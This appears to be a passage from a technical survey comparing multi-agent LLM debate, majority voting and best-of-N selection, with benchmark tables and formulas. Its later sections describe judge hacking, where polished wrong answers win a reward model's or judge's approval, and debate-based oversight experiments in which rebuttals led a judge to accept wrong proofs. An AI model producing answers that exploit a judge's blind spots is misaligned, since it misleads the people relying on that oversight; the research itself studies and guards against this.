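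*Voting or Consensus?* found that models can do better when they communicate less. In its standard setup, three models speak in turn, so the second has read the first's answer before giving its own. In another version, the models answer separately, without discussion, and see only the solutions from the previous round. This raised accuracy on StrategyQA from 58.3% to 65.7%. Separate first drafts followed by ordinary discussion gained only 3.3 points on average, so restricting later messages seems to have helped too. The version without discussion is close to Du and colleagues' original method.

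### More rounds or more models

Du and colleagues found that arithmetic scores rose with the number of copies of the model. Scores also rose with each round up to the fourth, then levelled off. Later studies confirm that adding models helps more than adding rounds, and several found that long discussions make answers worse.

On StrategyQA, *Voting or Consensus?* found that accuracy fell slightly as the number of rounds before the vote increased from one to ten, apart from an unexplained jump at ten. Accuracy rose slightly as the number of models increased from one to ten. *L-MAD* found the same pattern on legal questions with two to five copies of Qwen3-8B and one to five rounds. This makes sense if most of the benefit comes from separate attempts, because adding a model adds an attempt, while adding a round only has the same models reread each other's answers.

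The benefit of later rounds also depends on what the models write in them. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, ordinary debate gained less than half a point between rounds three and five on both AIME and GPQA-Diamond, while one-to-one advice gained about 1.2 points on each.

When Liang and colleagues added debaters, human ratings of the translations fell from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. A manual check suggested that the debaters lost track of one another's views as the text grew longer, a weakness of 2023 models that may matter less now. Running the debate for a fixed number of rounds did not help either. The translations scored highest after the first round, and even that score was lower than when the judge chose when to stop.

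### Voting or reaching agreement

*Voting or Consensus?* compared seven ways to end a discussion, mainly using Llama 3 8B. Three were consensus rules, which differed in how many models had to agree. In the other four, the models voted after at least three rounds of discussion. Depending on the rule, each model cast one vote, ranked the answers, divided 25 points among them, or approved as many as it liked.

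Approval voting produced no decision in 59% of cases, often because the models approved every answer. The table gives the average for the other voting rules and for the three consensus rules.

| Test | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
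| StrategyQA (several-step questions) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The paper recommends consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks, where voting scored 13.2 points higher on average. But that average combines a gap of 26.4 points on the murder mysteries with one of 0.2 on StrategyQA, so the type of task doesn't predict very well which rule will do better. Groups that had to agree also discussed less, averaging 1.42 rounds compared with 3.38 for groups that voted.

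*L-MAD* found that the better rule for ending a debate, voting or consensus, depends on the size of the model, and that neither rule can make debate help a group of weak models. On its legal questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 71.9% alone, 68.5% with voting and 64.5% with consensus. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of the same size, rose from 81.6% alone to 89.4% with voting and 87.2% with consensus. The stronger Qwen3-32B scored 89.2% alone and slightly lower with either kind of debate.

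### What a group debate costs

Suppose five models each write a 500-token answer and then revise it three times. They write 20 answers, or 10,000 tokens, while a plain vote takes five answers, or 2,500 tokens. If each model reads all five current answers before each revision, the group also reads 5 × 5 × 500 × 3 = 37,500 tokens. In total, the debate uses 19 times as many tokens as the vote, not counting the question. Providers often charge less for tokens a model reads than for those it writes. If reading costs a third as much, the debate costs nine times as much as the vote.

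Doubling the number of models doubles the tokens written but quadruples the tokens read, because twice as many models each read twice as many answers. If the models reread the whole transcript each time instead of only the latest answers, the number of tokens read in the example doubles to 75,000.

Restricting who reads whom cuts only the reading:

| Layout for five models | Answers read per revision | Tokens read in three revisions |
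|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads all five answers | 25 | 37,500 |
| Each reads its own answer and two neighbours' | 15 | 22,500 |
| One central model reads all five, the rest read their own and the central model's | 13 | 19,500 |

Debate also takes longer, because no model can start revising until the others have finished. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on school maths problems. One round of answers took about 10 seconds per problem, and five rounds took 42 seconds.

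### Debating only when the first answer is doubtful

The largest savings come from skipping the debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) has one model, the leader, answer alone. The software then checks the probabilities the leader computed for the tokens of its final answer. It treats the answer as doubtful if the least likely token has a low enough probability or if the probabilities are spread widely enough over alternatives. A second model then criticises the doubtful answer, and the leader revises it. If the answer is still doubtful, the leader reads a message from a supporting model and, if necessary, from another in the role of an expert. Only the leader reads the other models' messages, one model at a time.

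The table compares this with a vote among seven answers and a two-round debate among three models.

| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500 | Tokens per question | GPT-4.1-mini on the hardest maths problems | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 80.0% | 700 | 79.8% | 1,600 |
| Vote | 86.4% | 5,200 | 84.7% | 11,700 |
| Full debate | 74.8% | 11,800 | 86.4% | 29,100 |
| Debate only when in doubt | 87.2% | 1,100 | 86.6% | 2,600 |

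The selective method matched or slightly beat the best alternative while using about a tenth of the tokens of a full debate. Its lead over the vote on MATH-500 is under one point, which could be chance on a set of 500 problems.

Yoa and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the improvement over the leader alone:

gain ≥ u × ρ × δ

Here *u* is the share of questions on which the leader is uncertain, ρ is the chance that a model it then consults has a useful correct answer, and δ is the increase in the leader's accuracy from reading that answer. If the leader is uncertain about 20% of its answers, half the consultations produce a useful correct answer, and reading one raises accuracy by 30 percentage points, the overall gain is at least 3 points. The bound assumes that consultations without a correct answer do no harm on average, an assumption that persuasive false objections would break.

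The method also depends on the leader being less confident when it is wrong. Across 2,000 answers to MATH-500 problems, accuracy was 50.9% when the least likely answer token had a probability below 0.5, and 85.5% when it was at least 0.99. Confidence is a useful signal, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was still wrong, and the method would return those unchallenged.

### Stopping when more discussion will not help

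Morandi's method starts every debate and then decides after each round whether to continue. It adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised for stopping an experiment as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A judging model gives each round a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how closely the answers agree. From practice debates with known answers, the developer estimates how likely each score is when the group has settled on a right answer, f₁(s), and when it hasn't, f₀(s). The software then adds up

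Λ = log[f₁(s₁) / f₀(s₁)] + log[f₁(s₂) / f₀(s₂)] + …

It accepts the group's answer if Λ reaches 2.94 and classifies the group as not converging if Λ falls to −2.94. These limits, ±log(0.95/0.05), are meant to keep the error rate at or below 5% in each direction. If Λ reaches neither limit, the debate ends after eight rounds. In one worked example, a first-round score of 0.85 contributes 4.71 and ends the debate at once, while a score near 0.55 contributes almost nothing.

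In simulations, the rule ended debates after about two and a half rounds. This is weak evidence about real debates, because Morandi had chosen the simulated score distributions to produce roughly that number. The test with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more informative. It used 200 questions from each of two sets, and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored agreement.

| Test | Measure | Vote among three answers | Five-round debate | Stopping rule |
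|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| | Model calls | 3 | 15 | 4.06 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Accuracy | 94.4% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| | Model calls | 3 | 15 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the rule nearly always ended the process after the first answers, so the models hardly debated. On MMLU, the debate reached the eight-round limit 99.5% of the time and used twice as much compute as the fixed debate. In the practice debates on MMLU, agreement scores had averaged 0.93 when the group was right and 0.95 when it was wrong, so they were no help in deciding which answers to trust. None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant, and the three-answer vote used the least compute on both tests.

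The practice debates are probably the most useful part of the method. With 40 questions per subject, they showed that agreement was informative in school maths but not in the multiple-choice exam. A developer who saw the exam result could skip the debate and use the vote.

### Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode

Some companies now sell group discussion among models. xAI offers a version of Grok 4.20 that runs several agents on one request. Vercel, a cloud company that resells access to it, dates the release to 9 March 2026. xAI's developer documentation now carries the name SpaceXSI. According to its *Multi Agent* page, last updated on 24 November 2026, the customer chooses 4 or 16 agents, which "discuss and collaborate" on the query and can search the web and run code. A leader agent combines their findings and writes the answer.

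The customer pays for every agent's tokens but by default sees only the leader's tool calls and final answer. The other agents' work is available only in encrypted form, so a customer can't check whether one agent corrected another. The documentation doesn't specify which agents read each other's answers, how many rounds there are, or how the leader handles disagreement. It recommends 16 agents for complex research but gives no accuracy figures for either setting.

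Other websites make claims that fill some of these gaps. Hanks writes in *Grok 4.20*, a post on the software company Verdent's blog, that the agents "cross-verify each other's outputs". The documentation mentions cross-referencing findings, which could just mean comparing web sources. Vercel says the multi-agent version has the same low hallucination rate as the other Grok 4.20 models. The best-known figures come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that Grok 4.20 scored 48 on the company's general index with reasoning switched on. In another test, it avoided making up an answer 78% of the time when it didn't know the right one. xAI sells the reasoning model separately from the multi-agent one, and The Decoder does not attribute either score to the multi-agent mode.

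None of these figures isolate the effect of the exchange. A test would have to give the same number of agents the same tools and token budget, let them communicate in only one of two conditions, and have the leader write the answer in both. xAI has since introduced newer models, including Grok 4.6, announced in August in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), but Grok 4.20 is still the only model the documentation lists for multi-agent use.

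## Whether discussion adds anything to a majority vote

A majority vote among answers produced independently is often more accurate than a single answer. When a debate ends in a vote, the voting alone may therefore account for all of the improvement.

### Matching the number of answers

In 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated Du and colleagues' debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They kept the prompts but used all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K school maths test instead of the original 100. They also compared the debate with a majority vote over the same number of answers.

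| Answers written per problem | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

A single answer scored 76.7%. Debate with one revision looks slightly better than a vote among three answers, but adding three more separate answers to the vote helped more than the revision did. A second revision added nothing, while increasing the vote from six answers to nine added almost three points. Huang and colleagues concluded that this kind of debate makes answers consistent, much as a vote does, except that the models choose the winning answer instead of counting votes.

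The dispute continued in papers such as Smit and colleagues' *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2024), where MAD stands for multi-agent debate. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Zhang and colleagues called for better evaluation and for groups made up of different models.

Yoa and colleagues compared majority voting with debate on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. On three sets of maths problems, a vote among seven answers beat a two-round debate among three models in four of six comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The debates used more than twice as many tokens in all six.

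Their own method debates only when the first answer is doubtful. Five separate runs of it followed by a vote solved 88.0% of the MATH-500 problems, against 86.4% for the plain vote with nearly the same number of tokens. The difference is only eight problems out of 500, but it suggests that the gains from criticism within each attempt and voting across attempts can add up.

### Five copies on seven tests

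*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of discussion. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the researchers counted the votes either immediately or after the copies had a discussion. They tried three layouts for the discussion: every copy read all the answers, each copy read only some of them, or a central copy combined them. Each discussion lasted two, three or five rounds.

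The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The debate column shows the setting with the best average, in which every copy read every answer for two rounds.

| Test | One copy | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
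| Choosing how a passage continues | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common-sense questions | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Which chatbot reply people preferred | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| Average | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |

The majority vote's lead over debate comes entirely from the arithmetic test. On the other six tests, debate averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. This suggests that, for this model, discussion greatly lowered accuracy on arithmetic and otherwise made little difference.

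The vote's advantage was broader with Llama 3.1 8B. A single copy averaged 62.0%, the best debate setting 69.9% and the vote 72.4%. The vote scored higher than that debate setting on six of the seven tests. Longer discussions usually lowered the average for both models.

These comparisons favour debate in two ways. Choi and colleagues used the best of nine debate settings, and the vote used only the five initial answers, while a debate with two rounds of revision produced 15.

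They also checked whether the result depended on using small, identical copies. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best debates scored within half a point of each other on the two tests they ran. Giving the copies different professional roles, such as doctor and psychologist, helped debate a little in medicine, where its best setting scored 84.2% and the vote scored 82.4%. In school maths, where the roles included a lawyer and an economist, the vote scored 93.7% and debate scored 89.0%.

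### Why reading other answers may not help on average

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple mathematical model of belief. Each copy gives every possible answer a weight, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. The higher the belief, the more likely the copy is to give that answer. When a copy reads the other copies' answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each copy that gave that answer.

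With two possible answers,

new belief in the right answer = (a + c) / (a + b + n)

where a and b are the old weights for the right and wrong answers, n is the number of answers the copy reads, and c is how many of them are right.

Suppose a copy's weights are 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads five answers from copies with the same belief. Each is right with probability 0.6, so on average three are right and two are wrong. Adding these to the weights gives averages of 6 and 4, which leaves the expected belief at 0.6. In any one round the belief can change, rising to 0.8 if all five answers are right or falling to 0.3 if all five are wrong. These changes cancel on average, so the expected belief stays at 0.6 however many rounds follow.

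Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. Choi and colleagues prove that a copy's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the copies it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition.

Voting does better because it combines separate chances of being right. The probability that at least three of five independent copies are right is

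0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.68

so a vote turns 60% into 68% without changing anybody's belief. With more than two possible answers, the right one does not even need a probability above half. As long as it is the most likely single answer, a large enough vote will almost certainly choose it.

Discussion can reduce this benefit. In the example, a vote is right 66.7% of the time after one round of reading and 66.2% after two. All five copies have read the same answers, so if the first answers are mostly wrong, they push every copy towards the wrong answer. The effect reverses on questions where the copies lean towards a wrong answer. If each copy is right with probability 0.4, a vote is right 32% of the time, and one round of discussion raises that to 33%.

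In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of individual copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. The arithmetic results fit the theorem poorly, though. After three rounds in which every Qwen copy read every answer, the group's vote was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 81.4% for a copy working alone. Copies that merely mixed their answers would not lose that much accuracy, so the discussion must have done some harm that the theoretical model leaves out.

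### Making right answers count for more

For discussion to raise expected accuracy, rather than leave it unchanged as in a martingale, something has to make right answers more influential than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first tested an ideal case, in which the software used the answer key to lock in any right answer as soon as a copy gave it. After five rounds in which every copy read every answer, accuracy in formal logic rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. The method requires knowing the answers in advance, but the result shows how much accuracy the copies lose by abandoning right answers.

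They then tried two rules that don't require knowing the correct answer. Under one, a copy keeps its answer if it matched the last round's majority. Under the other, it has a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer and otherwise writes a new one. Both rules raised debate's average, to 76.3% at best, slightly below the 76.9% of a plain vote. Since both treat the majority's answer as correct, they mainly move the debate's result back towards the initial vote.

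### When one argument can outweigh four votes

The copies in this model count answers and ignore the reasoning behind them. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, proved a more favourable result by letting the content of a response matter. They assume that behind every response is a way of understanding the question, which they call a latent concept. After reading the other responses, a model's belief in a concept θ is proportional to

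P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

Here P(θ) is the model's initial belief in the concept, x is the question, and z₁ to zₙ are the responses. A response shifts the belief more when its likelihood differs more between concepts, so a vague response has little effect.

Suppose two readings of a question seem equally plausible at first, and five copies of a model answer it. One copy gives a precise argument that is four times as likely under the right reading as under the wrong one. The other four give a wrong answer, but their reasoning is so loose that each response is only 1.2 times as likely under the wrong reading as under the right one. The combined evidence favours the right reading by 4 to 1.2⁴, or about 4 to 2.1, which raises its probability from 50% to 66%, whereas a majority vote would have chosen the wrong reading by four to one.

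Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the answer after debate is more likely to be right than a vote among the first answers. They assume that:

- the right concept makes the right answer more likely than any other concept does
- the question itself is more likely under the right concept
- no model rules out any concept in advance
- the responses are independent once the concept is fixed
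- at least one first response fits the right concept better than any other.

The last condition often fails on hard questions, and even when it holds, one good response may not be enough. If the four wrong responses in the example were each twice as likely under the wrong reading, the evidence would favour that reading by 16 to 4, and belief in the right one would fall to 20%. Persuasive wrong answers could overturn a correct majority in the same way. The result therefore depends on good arguments being more distinctive than bad ones most of the time.

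The independence condition is also doubtful for copies of one model. If all four make the same mistake for the same reason, the formula still counts their answers as four separate pieces of evidence. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) analyses debate with the same product of probabilities and finds that varied responses can strengthen a correct hypothesis, but correlated responses can reinforce a shared misconception.

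The two theorems are compatible because Choi and colleagues assume that models treat every answer alike, while Hu and colleagues assume that models can recognise a good argument. Hu and colleagues also report that debate was more accurate than majority voting in experiments where groups of models judged other models' outputs. However, their proof compares debate with a vote among only the first answers, which uses far less computation than debate.

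### A more varied start and honest confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed two parts of the process that Choi and colleagues had modelled. They started the debate with a wider range of answers and trained the copies to state their confidence.

For the varied start, a model writes ten answers, and the software picks five that include as many different final answers as possible. This makes the debate more likely to include the right answer. Compared with five ordinary answers, the share of questions on which at least one of the five was right rose from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

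Picking answers for variety discards some of the information about how often each answer recurs, which a vote relies on. In ordinary debates, variety was also only weakly correlated with the gain from debate, at 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama across 26,624 debates per model. Debate did tend to help more on harder tests, where the first answers varied more.

Each copy gives a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer, and in the mathematical version that score determines how much weight the answer adds to the update. If right answers in the earlier example add 0.8 each and wrong ones add 0.5, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.64 after one round. If the copies are more confident when they are wrong, and the two weights swap, it falls to 0.56. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises on average when confidence is correlated with correctness,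 which makes the process a submartingale.

Language models often overstate their confidence, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to correct this overconfidence. With the score rescaled to a number w between 0 and 1, the reward was proportional to log w for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one. A copy that gives a score of 0.9 loses 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. A further reward for right answers trained the copies to use one another's scores. This training changes the models' weights, so the method is no longer purely an inference-time one.

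The table gives the average accuracy over six tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with a varied start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Ordinary debate again did worse than the majority vote, and both changes raised it above the vote. The varied start beat the vote by only about a point or less, and on the broad MMLU exam it did worse than the vote with both models. It also sampled ten answers before the debate began, so a vote among ten or more answers would have been a fairer comparison.

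Confidence training helped more, but it also gave the debaters an advantage unrelated to discussion, because the researchers trained them partly on question sets from the same sources as the tests. The researchers did not report a vote among the trained models' separate answers. Such a vote, which could also weight each answer by its stated confidence, might capture much of the gain without any copy reading another's answer.

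### Counting what a debate recovers and what it spoils

A majority vote discards some right answers. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many by having three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The final answers split two to one on 686 questions, and the outvoted model was right on 175 of those. The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions, while at least one model was right on 84.3%.

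Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, call this gap recoverable headroom, meaning the share of questions on which some model gave the right answer but the majority vote missed it. They measure it on the first answers, before any discussion, and divide the effect of a debate into three parts:

gain over the vote = H × R + N × I − V × L

- H is the recoverable headroom, and R is the fraction of those questions that the debate gets right.
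- N is the share of questions on which no first answer was right, and I is the fraction of those that the debate gets right anyway.
- V is the share of questions that the vote gets right, and L is the fraction of those that the debate gets wrong.

Suppose a majority vote gets 70 of 100 questions right. On 12 others, a right answer was outvoted, and on the remaining 18, no model gave it. If debate recovers half of the 12, it gains 6 right answers, and if it finds the answer to 5% of the 18, it gains another 0.9. If it also turns 4% of the 70 right answers wrong, it loses 2.8, for a net gain of 4.1. If it turns 10% of them wrong, it loses 7, for a net loss of 0.1.

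Overruling the majority can introduce more errors than it fixes, as a critic's false alarms can. He and colleagues had a language model read their split debates and decide which side was right. It restored many correct answers that had been outvoted, but it also overturned so many correct majorities that accuracy fell. A small statistical classifier did better by overruling the majority less often. It used features such as whether the outvoted model had held its position and brought new evidence. When it changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one, the change was an improvement 81.2% of the time.

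The formula is true by definition, so it cannot predict whether a debate will succeed. But a developer who has a few hundred questions with known answers can measure H from the models' first answers alone. If H is two points, discussion can gain at most two points by recovering correct answers that were outvoted. Any further gain would have to come from questions that every model first got wrong.

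Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a shorter identity in *DIANOIA*, in which accuracy equals coverage (the share of questions on which at least one proposal is right) multiplied by efficiency (the rate at which the system turns those proposals into right final answers). The models that He and colleagues tested had coverage of 84.3% and efficiency of about 88%. Reliable outside evidence, such as the result of running a program, can raise efficiency because it favours right answers regardless of how popular they are.

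### A recent result in favour of debate

Zhao and colleagues compared debate with voting on two fairly small models. In the debate, four copies of the model revised their answers, and the researchers counted the votes after round three. The plain vote used 20 separate answers. The two methods made roughly the same number of model calls, but the debate probably used more tokens because the debaters also took one another's answers as input. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

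| Test | Vote among 20 | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| AMC12 (competition maths) | 91.2% | 92.7% |
| MATH-500 | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 49.1% | 52.3% |
| Moral questions | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Chemistry | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| Computer science | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| Accounting | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Medicine | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Average | 71.6% | 74.8% |

Debate beats majority vote by an average of 3.2 points across the eight tests, and 2.5 of those points come from the test of moral questions. Debate got 30 of that test's 60 questions right, while majority vote got 18. On the other seven tests, debate leads by an average of 0.8 points.

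The score on the moral questions is also hard to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same kind of debate five more times, it averaged 67.7% on these questions, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, far above the original 50.0%. The repeats raised debate's overall average to 76.7%, which would widen its lead, but the researchers did not repeat the vote. With OLMo-3-7B, debate scored 60.1% and the vote 58.2%, although the vote scored higher on four of the eight tests.

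A separate control gives better evidence that discussion improved accuracy. The full system ends with a vote and uses a judge to break ties, so its gain could have come from the judge. Zhao and colleagues applied this final step to the answers from every round. Averaged over four groups of agents and five tests, accuracy was 76.1% for a vote on the first answers and 76.5% with the judge breaking ties. With the same final step after three rounds of discussion, it was 78.5%, so the discussion added about two points. The control does not show whether using the same computation to generate more separate answers would have added as much.

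To raise the headroom, Zhao and colleagues also built groups whose members tended to get different questions right. They made several hundred variants of a model by adding small random changes to its weights, then picked four complementary ones using either known answers or only the agreement among the variants. Over five runs, these groups beat ordinary debate by 1.0 to 2.0 points. The gains are small for the effort of testing hundreds of variants, but they support the idea that the choice of first answers limits what a debate can achieve.

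### What happens to the outvoted answers

As the models come to agree, right answers can disappear from the discussion. In one of Zhao and colleagues' Qwen3-4B groups, at least one member initially had the right answer on 84.0% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 72.3%. After five rounds of debate, the vote was right on 76.3%, a gain equal to about a third of the initial gap. By then, the share of questions on which any member had the right answer had fallen to the same 76.3%, so there were no outvoted right answers left for another round to recover.

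*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a milder form of this with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. The share of questions on which at least one copy had the right answer fell during debate, from 75% to 73% on one test and from 93% to 91% on a second. When each copy reviewed its own work without seeing the others', the share stayed at 75% on the first test and rose to 94% on the second. Debate scored 90% on the second test, compared with 85% for a single copy, but used 14.6 times as many tokens.

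The reasoning model also revised far fewer of its answers, between 2.2% and 6.1%, compared with 42% to 90% for older models of a similar size without a reasoning mode. A copy that rarely changes its answer is less likely to abandon a right one, but the other copies also have little chance of correcting it when it is wrong.

Whether the remaining changes are improvements depends on how the models respond to arguments. Zhao and colleagues tested this by keeping the question and candidate answers fixed and varying only what a copy of the model read from its peers. They took real explanations that had led to right and wrong answers, removed every mention of the answer, and matched them for length. In both models and on both tests, the odds of the right answer were on average at least seven times as high after explanations that had led to right answers as after those that had led to wrong ones.

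This contradicts the assumption that models only count one another's answers, at least for these two models. The ability to do more than count may be fairly recent in small models. In the same paper, debate barely improved on Qwen2.5-3B's initial vote, much as Choi and colleagues' theorem predicts, while Qwen3-4B kept a lead from round to round.

Even so, a model that responds to good reasoning does not always recover the headroom. On MATH-500, all four groups built from OLMo-3-7B started with 3.3 to 6.3 points of headroom, and all four scored lower after the debate than their initial majority vote.

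## Choosing among many answers by the criticism they survive

A judge that scores each answer separately can recover a right answer that only one model gives, which a vote can't do. The simplest way to use such a judge is best-of-N, which samples N answers, has the judge score each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. The models don't revise anything, so right answers don't disappear from the pool as they can in a discussion, but the choice among them depends entirely on the judge's scores.

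### When more answers make the result worse

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge scores each of these 0.8. Another 48% are wrong in ways the judge can see, and score 0.3. The remaining 2% are wrong but so polished that they score 0.95. Best-of-N then returns a right answer only if the sample contains at least one right answer and no polished wrong one, which has a probability of

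0.98^N − 0.48^N

The first term is the chance that the sample contains no polished wrong answer. The second subtracts the chance that every answer is visibly wrong. Accuracy rises from 50% with one answer to 88% with five, then falls to 82% with ten and 13% with a hundred, while the winning answer's average score keeps rising.

In judge hacking, answers win the judge's approval more often without being right more often. This can happen even when the model doesn't target the judge's weakness, because a larger sample contains more rare answers, and the selection rule picks the ones the judge overrates.

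In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Their "hacking threshold" is the point beyond which choosing among more answers lowers true quality, which is five answers in the example. They also prove that, under some assumptions about the scores, true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. A developer who has some questions with known answers can therefore look for the threshold by trying a few values of N.

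The fall can be steep in practice. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, and chose among them with a reward model, which is trained to score answers.

| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
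| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Yu and colleagues explain that a reward model is fairly reliable on typical answers, but a large sample also contains unusual ones, which can earn high scores for features such as formatting. They subtract a penalty for how unusual an answer is, as measured by a second network trained on typical answers. This raised GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 to 81.1%. On BBH-Hard, however, using the reward model lowered accuracy. The penalized score reached 11.0%, while choosing the most typical answer without the reward model reached 22.1%.

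Penalizing unusual answers would also penalize a correct answer that the model rarely finds. A critic can instead look for errors in the answer's claims.

### Scoring an answer by its worst criticism

Adding a critic to best-of-N gives a four-step procedure, which approximates the general objective of debate at inference:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Sample several criticisms of each answer.
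3. Have the judge score each answer after reading each criticism of it.
4. Keep the answer whose lowest score is highest.

Here is an example with two answers and two criticisms of each:

| Answer | Score unopposed | After criticism A | After criticism B | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but wrong | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Direct selection chooses the wrong answer, which scores 0.9 against 0.7 for the right one. Selecting by each answer's worst score chooses the right answer, which scores 0.65 against 0.3. Criticism A does not identify the fault in the wrong answer, so a system that sampled only that criticism would still choose the wrong answer, by 0.8 to 0.7.

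A persuasive false criticism can reverse that result. Suppose a third criticism of each answer leaves the wrong one at 0.3 and wrongly lowers the right one to 0.2. The wrong answer now has the higher worst score, but the right answer still has the higher average over all three criticisms, 0.52 to 0.47, because one bad criticism has less effect on an average.

### Arcadia Alignment's tree of debates

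Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies how to oversee AI systems, tested this kind of selection in 2026. Its researchers wanted to predict the effects of training by debate using little compute. Their method leaves the model's weights fixed, so the results apply directly to debate at inference.

For each question, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each criticism. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. The judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, cost about $3 per question. It answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was right, and its score was

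P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where each P is the probability the judge computed for that word.

With these scores saved, the researchers could calculate the effect of best-of-n for different values of n without sampling again. Rank the K answers in a pool from 1 for the lowest score to K for the highest. If the software draws n answers, allowing repeats, and keeps the best, the probability that it keeps the answer of rank r is

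(r/K)^n − ((r − 1)/K)^n

The first term is the chance that every draw has rank r or lower, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. In a pool of 50, the top answer has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and 18% with ten. For an answer in the middle, the chance falls from 2% to about 0.03%.

For the critic, they reversed the ranking, so the criticism most damaging to the solution counts as the best. They calculated each solution's expected score under the chosen level of criticism, then applied best-of-n to the solutions using those scores. Accuracy is the total probability of selecting a correct solution.

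The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming contests), ARC-AGI-1 (coloured-grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right on more than 5% but at most 60% of attempts, so that selection could improve the results. They repeated the tests with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters and with two other open models as judges.

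### What the critic and the rebuttal added

Without a critic, the effect of best-of-N depended on the task. It raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles, but on the programming questions the judge accepted more solutions while fewer of them were right.

Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and Lean. The judge approved fewer of the selected solutions, though more of those selected were correct. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and the grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean, where the judge became more likely to accept wrong proofs.

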